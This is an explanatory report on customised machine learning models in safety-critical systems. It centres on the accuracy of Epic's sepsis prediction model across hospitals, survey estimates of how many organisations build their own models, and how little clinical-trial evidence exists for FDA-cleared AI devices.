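# Customised machine learning models in safety-critical systems: healthcare, self-driving cars and aviation

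## What is a safety-critical system, and what is a customised model?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or severe damage to property or the environment. Aircraft flight controls, car brakes, radiotherapy machines and nuclear reactor controls are standard examples. Engineers traditionally build such systems from parts whose behaviour they can specify in writing and then check against the specification. Hospitals, vehicle makers and aviation companies now also use machine learning models, which are programs that derive their behaviour from example data instead of written rules. Some of these organisations use a customised model, which is one they have trained on their own records or bought and adjusted to their own conditions.

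*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) brings together much of the vocabulary in this field. An expert committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine wrote the report, which covers only physical harm to people, property and the environment. It leaves out the wider concerns that people group under "AI safety" in public debate, such as privacy and unfair decisions, but acknowledges that they deserve serious attention. Its account of the technology stops at the end of 2024.

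### Harm, hazard and risk

The committee adapted its definitions from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and in practice is usually a state of the system, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a reactor meltdown (very rare, catastrophic) and a car crash (common, usually less severe) can be measured on the same scale. The probability depends on how many people face the hazard, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

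Sepsis prediction in hospitals is one example. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that gives every adult patient a sepsis score between 0 and 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. The hazard is a low score for a patient who is developing sepsis. The risk depends on how many patients the model scores, how often it misses sepsis, and whether a nurse notices the patient's condition anyway. It also depends on how severe the harm is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality.

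A model that only displays a score on a screen can still be part of a safety-critical system. The score alone injures nobody, but the system also includes the alert and the staff who respond to it or come to assume that no alert means no danger. The National Academies list diagnostic assistance among the common classes of safety-critical system, alongside ventilators and defibrillators.

No system has zero risk, so engineers need the idea of tolerable risk, which is the level of risk that society accepts in a given use. For example, society accepts more risk from a military flight than from a commercial flight in the same aircraft, and the Wright brothers accepted far more than any airline passenger would today. ISO/IEC advise reviewing the level when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. Engineers should not set the level alone, because setting it too high leads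 to deaths and setting it too low can stop a useful technology before it matures.

Safety, on this account, is the absence of intolerable risk, and it is a matter of degree. Commercial jets, for example, are extremely safe but not perfectly safe. Their fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights in 2022, which the National Academies translate into one person flying daily for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. ISO/IEC recommend avoiding the word "safety" where possible, and writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers tend to take "safe" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

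Engineers assign a system an assurance level based on how serious a failure could be, and that level determines how rigorously the system must be developed. On one common four-level scale, a traffic light might need the lowest level and an aircraft's electronic flight controls the highest.

### Accidents and attacks

Safety, in the narrow sense, concerns accidental harm, while security concerns harm by an adversary who wants the system to fail or wants something from it. Many security breaches hurt nobody physically. If an intruder copies a hospital's patient records, the hospital has a serious privacy problem, but its sepsis score still works. If the intruder alters the laboratory results used to calculate the score, the breach can become a safety failure, because a patient with sepsis may get a low score and late antibiotics.

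The National Academies describe similar routes in other sectors, though as scenarios rather than recorded cases. An attacker who takes over the model in a vehicle or drone could steer it into a collision, and an attack on a power grid could cut electricity to hospitals. In 2018, researchers demonstrated a way to cause a failure without breaking into anything. They placed carefully designed stickers on stop signs, and a vision model classified the signs as speed limits. Such an input, altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, is called an adversarial example.

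The distinction matters when estimating risk. An engineer can estimate the probability of an accident from how often the conditions that trigger it occur. But an adversary looks for an input that makes the system fail and produces it deliberately, so it offers little protection that the input rarely occurs naturally.

### How developers train and test a model

*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) describes four stages into which the work is commonly divided: preparing data, training, verification and deployment. For a sepsis score, the data are records of past hospital visits. Each record contains measurements (age, vital signs, laboratory values, medication) and a label for whether the patient had sepsis. The training algorithm starts with a poor predictor and adjusts its numerical parameters step by step to reduce the "loss", a measure of its errors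 on those visits.

A model can have a low loss on past visits and still do poorly on new ones, since it may have fitted chance patterns in the training data. Developers therefore test it on data that they kept out of training. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did this with version 2 of the Epic score. Dutta and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, then ran it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores.

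They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the usual statistic, to measure how well the score ranked patients. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis that the team had used in training. For the same model and patients, it was 0.94 and 0.85 under two other established definitions.

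That spread illustrates the National Academies' point that the specification of any learned component is its set of training examples, whereas a conventional component has a written specification. Whoever chooses the labels decides what the model is for. The specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

Testing on held-out data also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to train it. The National Academies give three causes: gaps in the training data, such as having stop signs photographed only in fair weather; simulated data that miss some feature of the real world; and changes in the mix of cases. Training usually achieves a low overall error by accepting more errors on rare cases, so the error rate rises wherever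 those cases are common. A model from a university hospital can fail in this way at a hospital that mainly treats military veterans or rural patients.

The performance of the first version of the Epic score, which hospitals used with fixed parameters, varied widely between places. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROC values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests. Some of that range probably reflects different definitions of sepsis. But when Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one definition at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the old score's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

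### Three ways to customise

An organisation uses an off-the-shelf model as the supplier delivers it. A customised model has been trained, fine-tuned or recalibrated for one organisation's task or data. These three operations change different amounts of the model.

When **training from scratch**, the operator or maker collects its own data and fits every parameter. For example, a car company might train a pedestrian detector on recordings from its own vehicles, or a hospital might build a risk score from its own records.

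An organisation **fine-tunes** an existing model by updating its parameters with local data. This is also the normal way to use a foundation model, a very large model that its developer trains on a broad collection of data and others adapt to narrower tasks.

**Recalibration.** The organisation leaves the model alone and corrects the numbers that come out of it. This is necessary because a score can rank patients well and still misstate their risk. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60 percent chance of sepsis. *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population*, a study of deaths after heart-valve implantation, describes the standard remedy: compare the predictions with actual local outcomes and fit a correction with two numbers, an intercept α and a slope β. On the log-odds scale, where the odds of a risk p are p/(1 − p), the usual form is:

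log-odds(corrected risk) = α + β × log-odds(predicted risk)

With α = 0 and β = 1, the predictions do not change. Suppose a hospital has fewer deaths than the model predicts, and the fit gives α = −0.7 and β = 1. A predicted risk of 20 percent then becomes about 11 percent. Any positive β keeps the patients in the same order of risk, so recalibration cannot correct a bad ranking.

A hospital can also leave the model unchanged and move only the threshold at which its output triggers an alarm. This changes which patients get attention. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60 percent of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught less than 60 percent of its cases.

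Real products do not always fit one category. Epic developed version 2 of its score on data from three other health systems. The model's structure and inputs are the same for every customer, but each customer fits the parameters to its own patients. Dutta and colleagues call their copy "locally trained", while Wong and colleagues call theirs "fine-tuned". Two hospitals with the same product therefore run different models, which matters more for safety than the label.

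### What a hospital gains and what it gives up

The case for customising is that patients and working practices differ between hospitals, and a model can account for these differences only if its data reflect them. *Prediction across healthcare settings* compared models that predict whether an emergency department will admit a patient. Models trained on each site's own data had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94, while a ready-made model from a single site had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85 at other sites. Some useful predictors, such as which team members were involved in the patient's care, had meaning only within one hospital.

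The sepsis score is further evidence that local fitting improves performance. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the tuned version 2 reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and beat version 1 at every site. But Epic had also replaced the underlying algorithm and addressed earlier criticisms of the method, so local fitting may not explain the whole improvement.

However, customisation makes it harder to know how well a model works. A supplier publishes results from testing its model at certain sites. A hospital that changes the parameters is running a model the supplier never tested, so those results are at best a guide to how it is likely to perform. Even without such changes, a supplier's results are not always a good guide. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools performed worse,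 and more variably, in outside tests than in the company's own reports. The review found only one published outside study of the newer versions that hospitals can localise. External validation, meaning a test on data from a place or time not used to build the model, is also harder to organise when every customer has a different copy. Wong's and Dutta's studies together cover five health systems, whereas Epic counted 95 organisations using version 2 in August 2025.

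The hospital can and should test its own copy. The National Academies say that the people who verify a model should be separate from those who build it, and should collect their own data. At Mass General Brigham, the same researchers trained and evaluated the model, though they evaluated it on later patients. They found no decline in performance over the study period. That result cannot rule out a decline after a change in laboratory equipment or admissions policy, because local training data always come from the past.

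Small hospitals may also have too few cases to customise a model with. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* tests one workaround, reusing the available records until the sample reaches the recommended minimum size. But resampling adds no new patients, so rare conditions stay rare in the data.

*Against reflexive recalibration* notes that researchers often call for adjustment to local needs without agreeing on how large a locality should be, and that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. A smaller locality allows a closer fit but provides fewer cases, and no general rule determines the right size.

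The National Academies say their most important finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and rarely talk to each other. This gap underlies the difficulties above. Machine learning researchers mostly judge a model by its average accuracy on a test set, while safety engineers start from a list of hazards and want evidence that the risk from each one is tolerable. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* that machine learning is not yet as reliable as critical applications require. An organisation that customises a model has to deal with this gap for a version that few outsiders will ever examine, and it is unclear whether anyone can show that such a model is as safe as the system around it must be.

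## How many organisations use customised models in critical systems?

Nobody has a reliable count. Getting one would require asking each organisation whether it uses a machine learning model, whether anyone trained or adjusted the model for that organisation, and whether an error by the model could injure someone. No known survey includes all three questions. The closest is a survey of US hospitals, whose results imply that in 2024 about 36 percent of them used at least one predictive model they had built themselves. No comparable figure exists for car makers or aviation companies.

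### Hospitals in the United States

The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade body, sends a questionnaire on information technology to the chief executive of every US hospital, including non-members. The person who knows the hospital's systems best, usually the chief information officer, fills it in. The 2024 round ran from April to September, and 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals replied, a response rate of 51 percent. Analysts then gave more weight to answers from the kinds of hospital that tend not to reply.

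In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals said they used a machine learning or other predictive model that displays its output, such as a risk score, in the electronic health record or a linked app, up from 66 percent in 2023. These percentages exclude hospitals that skipped the question or did not know. They include hospitals that use only older statistical formulas, such as APACHE IV, which grades how ill an intensive care patient is, so the share that uses machine learning in the strict sense is at most 71 percent.

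Another question was who had developed the models, and hospitals could tick several answers. The supplier of the health record had developed models for 80 percent, another company for 52 percent, and the hospital itself for 50 percent. It would be easy to read the last figure as half of all hospitals, but it is half of the hospitals that use predictive models. The breakdown by type of hospital confirms this. Among independent hospitals, 82 percent had models from their record supplier, which would be impossible if the base were all independent hospitals, because only 37 percent of those used any predictive model. The share of all hospitals with a self-developed model is therefore:

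0.71 × 0.50 = 0.355, or about 36 percent

The same multiplication works for particular groups of hospitals:

| Hospitals | Use predictive models | Of those, use self-developed models | Share of all hospitals in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2023 | 66% | 54% | 36% |
| All, 2024 | 71% | 50% | 36% |
| 400 beds or more, 2024 | 96% | 53% | 51% |
| Fewer than 100 beds, 2024 | 59% | 46% | 27% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system, 2024 | 86% | 55% | 47% |
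| Independent, 2024 | 37% | 23% | 9% |

More hospitals used predictive models in 2024 than in 2023, but the share with self-developed models did not grow. Hospitals that belong to a system are much more likely to have self-developed models than independent hospitals. This may partly be because a hospital chain can develop one model and install it everywhere, and each of its hospitals can then report it as self-developed. If so, there are far fewer separate models than hospitals using them.

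Chains may also explain an odd result among for-profit hospitals. Of those that used predictive models, the share with self-developed ones fell from 83 percent to 43 percent in a single year. The group had only 222 hospitals, so a few large chains could have caused the drop by changing their software, or just their survey answers. It seems unlikely that so many hospitals scrapped their models independently.

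A customised model also need not be self-developed. A hospital that fits version 2 of Epic's sepsis score to its own patients has a customised model, but its chief information officer would probably name Epic as the developer. The 36 percent leaves out any hospital whose only customised models are of this kind.

However, the figure includes models that have little to do with safety. Among hospitals with predictive models, 61 percent used them for billing in 2024, up from 36 percent a year earlier, and 67 percent used them for scheduling, such as predicting missed appointments. A hospital whose only self-developed model is for billing is still counted.

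The AHA did not ask which developer's model served which purpose, so nobody can remove the billing models from the total. A fifth of the hospitals with predictive models had none from their record supplier. Of these, 87 percent used models to predict inpatients' risks, such as sepsis or falls, and 73 percent used models for billing. Most hospitals in this group therefore had at least one clinical model from their own staff or another outside developer.

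At most roughly 36 percent of US hospitals have self-developed clinical models, and at most 71 percent have customised clinical models of any kind. Some errors in the 36 percent figure make it too high and others make it too low, so a reasonable central guess is that about a third of US hospitals have a customised clinical model, though the true figure could be well above or below that.

### Businesses in Europe

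The European Union runs a much larger survey that covers more kinds of technology but has less about safety. Every year, national statistics offices ask enterprises with at least ten staff about their use of information technology, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, combines the results. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) describes the 2021 round, in which the offices surveyed 148,000 of the EU's 1.5 million enterprises of that size.

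An enterprise counts as an AI user if it uses at least one of a list of technologies that includes text analysis, speech recognition, image recognition, machine learning for data analysis, and machines that move by observing their surroundings. On this definition, 7.7 percent of enterprises used AI in 2021 and 8.1 percent in 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence in Europe* on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu. The share rose to 13.48 percent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), and to 19.95 percent in 2025. Finland's 2026 results suggest that growth has continued, with the share there up 17 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

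Most of this use is not safety-critical. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* lists the most common uses in 2025 as analysing written language (11.8 percent of enterprises) and creating images, video or audio (9.5 percent). The listed technology that could most obviously cause physical injury is self-moving machines, which include self-driving vehicles, drones and autonomous robots. Only 1 percent of enterprises used them in 2021.

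The survey also includes a question on how enterprises acquired their AI, the closest any business survey comes to measuring customisation. In 2021, 53 percent of enterprises using AI had bought ready-to-use commercial software, and 38 percent had software that an outside provider had developed or modified for them. Open-source software modified by their own employees was used by 22 percent. The remaining category, at 28 percent, was for enterprises that had done the work in-house in some other way, but Eurostat's wording leaves it unclear whether this covers developing software, modifying commercial software, or both.

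These shares add up to 141 percent because enterprises could give several answers. Of the enterprises using AI, 53 percent had bought ready-made software. Assuming every user gave at least one answer, the other 47 percent must have used software that their own staff or a contractor had developed or modified. At most, 88 percent of users had such software, if the three groups that reported it did not overlap. Since 8 percent of enterprises used AI, roughly 4 to 7 percent of all enterprises had software that someone had developed or modified for them.

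Spain's national statistics institute, INE, publishes the split in more detail. In one round of the survey, 9.55 percent of Spanish enterprises used AI. Of those users:

- 41.10 percent bought off-the-shelf commercial software
- 37.97 percent hired outside providers to develop or modify software
- 25.69 percent had software developed by their own employees
- 19.39 percent had open-source software that their employees had modified
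- 15.85 percent had commercial software that their employees had modified.

In another round, INE's tables show almost the same share with AI developed by their own employees, 25.48 percent. Applying the EU calculation to Spain gives 6 to 9 percent of all enterprises with developed or modified software. About 2.5 percent of all Spanish enterprises had developed AI with their own employees.

Even these ranges do not measure customised models, because the question is about software. A company that connects a bought chatbot to its website has modified the software without changing the model's parameters. The 2021 split also may not hold for the 20 percent of enterprises that used AI in 2025. If at least 47 percent of these users had still developed or modified software, they would make up at least about 9 percent of all enterprises. But many newer users may have adopted ready-made text and image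 tools, in which case the proportion of users with customised software has probably fallen.

The survey also leaves out hospitals, which is a more basic limitation for this subject. Eurostat limits it to certain industries, including manufacturing, energy, transport, and information and communication, but not health care. The survey has also excluded finance since 2014, according to Eurostat's description of its methods.

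The published results group car and aircraft makers under manufacturing, and airlines under transport and storage, alongside many firms that do nothing comparable. An airline's maintenance model and a warehouse's chatbot count equally towards the transport figure. That figure was generally below 12 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, while electricity and other utilities reached 34 percent. Neither figure shows how much of the AI involves aircraft or power grid controls.

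### Developers of autonomous systems

Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, asked developers how serious a failure of their application would be. Of the 97 people who answered, 45 percent chose "catastrophic" or "hazardous", the two worst of the five grades in DO-178C, a standard for aviation software. Another 39 percent chose "major".

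The paper appeared in 2025, but the team collected the answers between April and June 2019, so they are evidence about practice seven years ago. The team recruited respondents through personal contacts, mailing lists, conferences and emails to more than 300 authors of research papers. About 40 percent of those who named an industry worked in the space industry, 16 percent in aviation, 13 percent in the military and 9 percent in the car industry. The team acknowledges that a high share of critical applications is to be expected when so many respondents come from fields where failures are expensive or deadly.

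The 45 percent is also not a share of machine learning systems. People could take part if they had worked on autonomous systems or had used model-based software engineering, in which developers design software with formal models, unrelated to machine learning, and often generate code from them. Of the 58 autonomous components that 38 respondents described in detail, only 12 percent, or about seven, used machine learning. Explicit rules were the most common method, at 35 percent.

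Multiplying 45 percent by 12 percent does not give the share of autonomous systems that were critical and used machine learning. The 45 percent is a share of people, the 12 percent is a share of components, and machine learning may be more or less common in critical applications than elsewhere. The survey shows that critical autonomous systems existed in several industries by 2019 and that many of them probably did not depend on machine learning. It cannot show how many organisations had them, particularly as several people from one organisation could have replied anonymously.

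### Why the figures differ

Survey results probably depend most on who is asked. In 2018, O'Reilly, a publisher and training company for software professionals, asked its own audience how their companies approached machine learning, and 51 percent of respondents used internal data science teams to build their models. By comparison, about 2.5 percent of Spanish enterprises had developed AI with their own employees.

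These two results are compatible because people who follow a technical publisher and choose to answer its questions about machine learning are much more likely than the average manager to work with a data science team. O'Reilly's figure describes that audience, and it would be wrong to read it as half of all companies.

Changes in reported AI use can also come partly from a change in which companies respond. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, advises caution in comparing the results of its *AI Survey 2026* (2026) with those of 2025. Participation rose by 20 percent, many more small companies replied, and the share of respondents from manufacturing fell by 10 percentage points. Official surveys reduce this problem by drawing their own samples. In Ireland, the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026) is also statutory, so participation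 should depend less on a company's interest in AI.

Large firms use AI far more often than small ones. Because the great majority of firms are small, an average over all firms mostly reflects small firms. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), a research note that has not been peer reviewed, reports that 23.06 percent of enterprises in Germany with 10 to 49 staff used AI in 2025, compared with 56.99 percent of those with 250 or more.

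Firm size affects customisation even more than it affects AI use, because large firms are more likely both to use AI and to develop it. In the Spanish round described above, 40.64 percent of large enterprises used AI, and 37.94 percent of those users had developed some of it with their own employees. That is about 15 percent of all large enterprises, compared with just over 1 percent of enterprises with 10 to 49 staff. Car makers, aircraft makers and hospital groups are mostly large organisations, so a national average probably understates how often they develop their own models, though a general business survey can't show by how much.

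Deciding what counts as AI is one of the main difficulties in measuring its use, because so many products now contain AI or claim to, according to *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a presentation at a symposium of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A respondent may not know whether the company's accounting package includes a machine learning model.

A broader definition can produce a much higher figure. RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) reports a Eurobarometer poll in which 42 percent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or "algorithmic management", about twice Eurostat's figure for 2025. Algorithmic management is software that helps managers assign tasks, plan shifts or judge performance, and it need not involve AI. The poll was also taken a year later with a different sample, so the definition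 probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Engineers say that a model is in production when an organisation relies on it in its normal work. In the Eurobarometer poll, most companies that used these systems did so in a limited and experimental way, but they still count as users. The AHA's question is stricter and covers only models that display their output in the health record or a linked app. Mass General Brigham ran its sepsis score for months without showing it to clinicians, and during that time the score alone would not have made the organisation count as a user. This distinction matters for safety because a model cannot delay treatment if nobody sees its output.

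### What a proper survey would ask

A proper survey would count models first and organisations second. An official body would start from complete lists of the hospitals, vehicle makers, aircraft makers and airlines in a country, and would draw a sample with enough small organisations to report on them separately. It would then ask each organisation to list the machine learning models it uses, or a random selection if there are too many, and to answer the following questions about each one:

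1. What does the model predict or control, and what is the worst injury or damage that a wrong output could plausibly cause?
2. Is the model on trial, running without anyone seeing its output, or part of normal operations?
3. Does the output act directly on equipment, or does a person decide what to do with it?
4. Who set the model's current parameters, and whose data did they use?
5. Has anyone recalibrated the output or changed an alarm threshold for local use?
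6. Does another organisation run exactly the same version?
7. How many patients, vehicles or flights did the model affect in the past year?

The first three answers would distinguish a sepsis alert from a billing tool, and a working system from an experiment. The fourth and fifth would show that a locally fitted Epic score is customised even though the hospital bought it. They would also distinguish a hospital that has changed only a threshold from one that has refitted the parameters. The sixth would let analysts count a model shared across a hospital chain once, rather than once per hospital.

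One person may not be able to answer every question in the survey. A chief information officer may know who supplied a model but not how clinicians respond to its alerts, and perhaps only the supplier knows how it set the parameters. The survey should therefore let the organisation consult its suppliers and clinical or engineering staff. It should also publish the number of "don't know" answers, because an organisation that cannot say who fitted a critical model has a safety problem.

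Confidentiality would be a harder problem in the car industry. Goseva-Popstojanova's team had few respondents from car companies, whereas a third of the respondents to its earlier survey on model-based engineering came from them. The team suggests that developers at these companies may not be legally free to discuss their work. A statutory survey that publishes only totals could overcome some of that reluctance, but a country may have only a handful of vehicle makers, and totals for so few can reveal what an individual company does. Counting vehicles would also be more informative than counting companies, since one maker can install the same machine learning model in every car it sells.

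## What do the models do in healthcare, and what happens when they fail?

Machine learning models in healthcare differ in how much human judgement comes between their output and the patient. A risk score in a hospital record affects a patient only through the staff who respond to it. Image-reading software has a more direct effect, because its output can determine how many radiologists look at a scan. A model that gives treatment advice proposes a therapy, but a doctor still has to prescribe it. Surgical guidance leaves the least time for judgement, because the surgeon moves an instrument inside the patient while watching a position calculated by software.

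Risk prediction is the most common clinical use of predictive models in US hospitals. In an American Hospital Association survey, more than 90 percent of hospitals with predictive models used them to predict inpatients' risks (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Only about 45 percent used them to recommend treatments, possibly because errors in treatment recommendations carry more risk.

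IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments that often differed from doctors' decisions. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) cites evaluations in which it agreed with clinical decisions 33 percent of the time in Denmark, and 12 percent for gastric cancer in China. Disagreement does not prove that the advice was wrong, since the doctors may have erred or followed different national guidelines, but a hospital gains little from advice that its doctors reject in two cases out of three.

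Image reading has a longer history. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first two AI devices in 1995, and both screened for cervical cancer, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Current products improve the quality of scans, mark possible tumours, or sort images so radiologists can spend more time on the suspicious ones.

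The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. A newer product, Smith+Nephew's TESSA, is for keyhole surgery on joints. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, July 2026) reports that TESSA builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy from an MRI or CT scan and overlays it on the live video from the operation.

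### Many devices, few trials

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by September 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76 percent, and cardiovascular medicine came second with 154. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI. The FDA addresses generative AI in a 2026 discussion paper, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

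This is a count of products, so it does not measure how many clinics use each one. It also leaves out many customised models because, according to MedTech Dive, federal regulation does not currently cover models that hospitals develop for themselves.

About 96 percent of the devices on the list reached the market because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually requires no new clinical trial. To measure how much clinical evidence exists anyway, Abulibdeh and colleagues followed the links from the FDA's summary pages to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials, for all 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They also searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for each device's name together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".

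Thirty-four devices, or 2.5 percent, were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. The register contained results for 12 devices, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices, or 0.2 percent, had a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently.

| Specialty | Share of devices with a registered trial | Number of devices |
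|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anaesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |
| Other | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |
| All | 2.5% | 34 of 1,357 |

Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, and three measured processes such as the speed of work. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people, and only nine enrolled more than 500. Twenty-three took place only in the United States. The team calls the trials prospective, but its own breakdown classifies four of them as retrospective.

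The count of 34 is probably too low. If a university tested a device after authorisation, its study might never appear on the FDA's summary page, and the PubMed search would find the paper only if it named the device and used one of the chosen terms. This may also partly explain why companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, since an FDA page is more likely to link to the manufacturer's own studies. But even if the true number of devices tested on patient outcomes were ten times higher, the share would still be only about 2 percent.

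Not every device needs such a trial. Software that makes a scan clearer can reasonably be judged on the clarity of the scan. The case for a trial is much stronger when software changes who gets a diagnosis or where a surgeon cuts, but even then the evidence is often limited. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8 percent of the device applications it covers reported no clinical testing, and 8.6 percent reported a formal clinical trial.

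Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that missing publications do not show that the FDA failed to check a device, since the agency receives information it does not publish. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the device cannot see that information.

### How the Epic sepsis model failed

The first version of Epic's sepsis score is the best-documented example of a clinical model that spread before outsiders had tested it. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into the patient's risk of sepsis. Every hospital used the same weights.

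*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan. The study compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7 percent of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random scoring and substantially worse than Epic had reported.

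At the alert threshold in the study, the model failed to identify 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, yet it generated alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. Those figures are enough to work out how many alerts were right. In 10,000 hospitalisations at the same rates:

- 700 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 33 percent of them, or 231
- the other 469 patients with sepsis get no alert
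- the model flags 1,800 patients in total, so 1,569 alerts are false
- 9,300 patients do not have sepsis, and 1,569 of these get an alert, or 17 percent.

The sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, is therefore 33 percent. The specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert, is 83 percent. The general formula for the share of alerts that are right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is:

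(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

= (0.33 × 0.07) / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two Houston emergency departments, reports the figure as 12 percent. Rounding in the inputs probably explains the difference. Staff would have had about seven false alarms for every correct alert, and the model missed two patients with sepsis for every one it flagged.

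A missed case can delay antibiotics, while a false alarm takes up staff time, may lead to unnecessary treatment, and makes staff more likely to ignore the next alert. A hospital can miss fewer cases by lowering the alert threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Only a model that ranks patients by risk more accurately can reduce both. The Michigan team could measure the errors but not the harm, because a retrospective comparison does not show which patients would have been treated earlier with a better model.

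### Why the results differed from Epic's, and between hospitals

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid, whereas the Michigan researchers used clinical signs and their timing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

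The model's inputs also included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well in tests partly by detecting that suspicion, but its warning then comes too late to be useful. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the gap between Epic's results and those of outsiders.

Results also differ between hospitals because sepsis is more common in some than in others. If sensitivity and specificity stay at the Michigan values but only 3 percent of patients have sepsis, the share of correct alerts falls from 13 percent to 6 percent. Such a hospital would get more than twice as many false alarms per correct alert, even if the model ranked patients equally well.

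Prevalence cannot explain the differences in AUROC, however, because AUROC does not depend directly on how common sepsis is. The differences more likely come from the mix of patients and local practice. Sepsis that begins in the community tends to be easier to predict than sepsis that begins in hospital, where patients often have several other serious conditions. Hospitals also differ in when they order blood tests and antibiotics, so fixed weights for those inputs can suit one hospital but not another.

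### What local fitting improved

In 2022, Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, which customers fit to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate in the test | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Alerts that were right |
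|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 39% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 44% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 72% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 60% | 0.92 | 20% |

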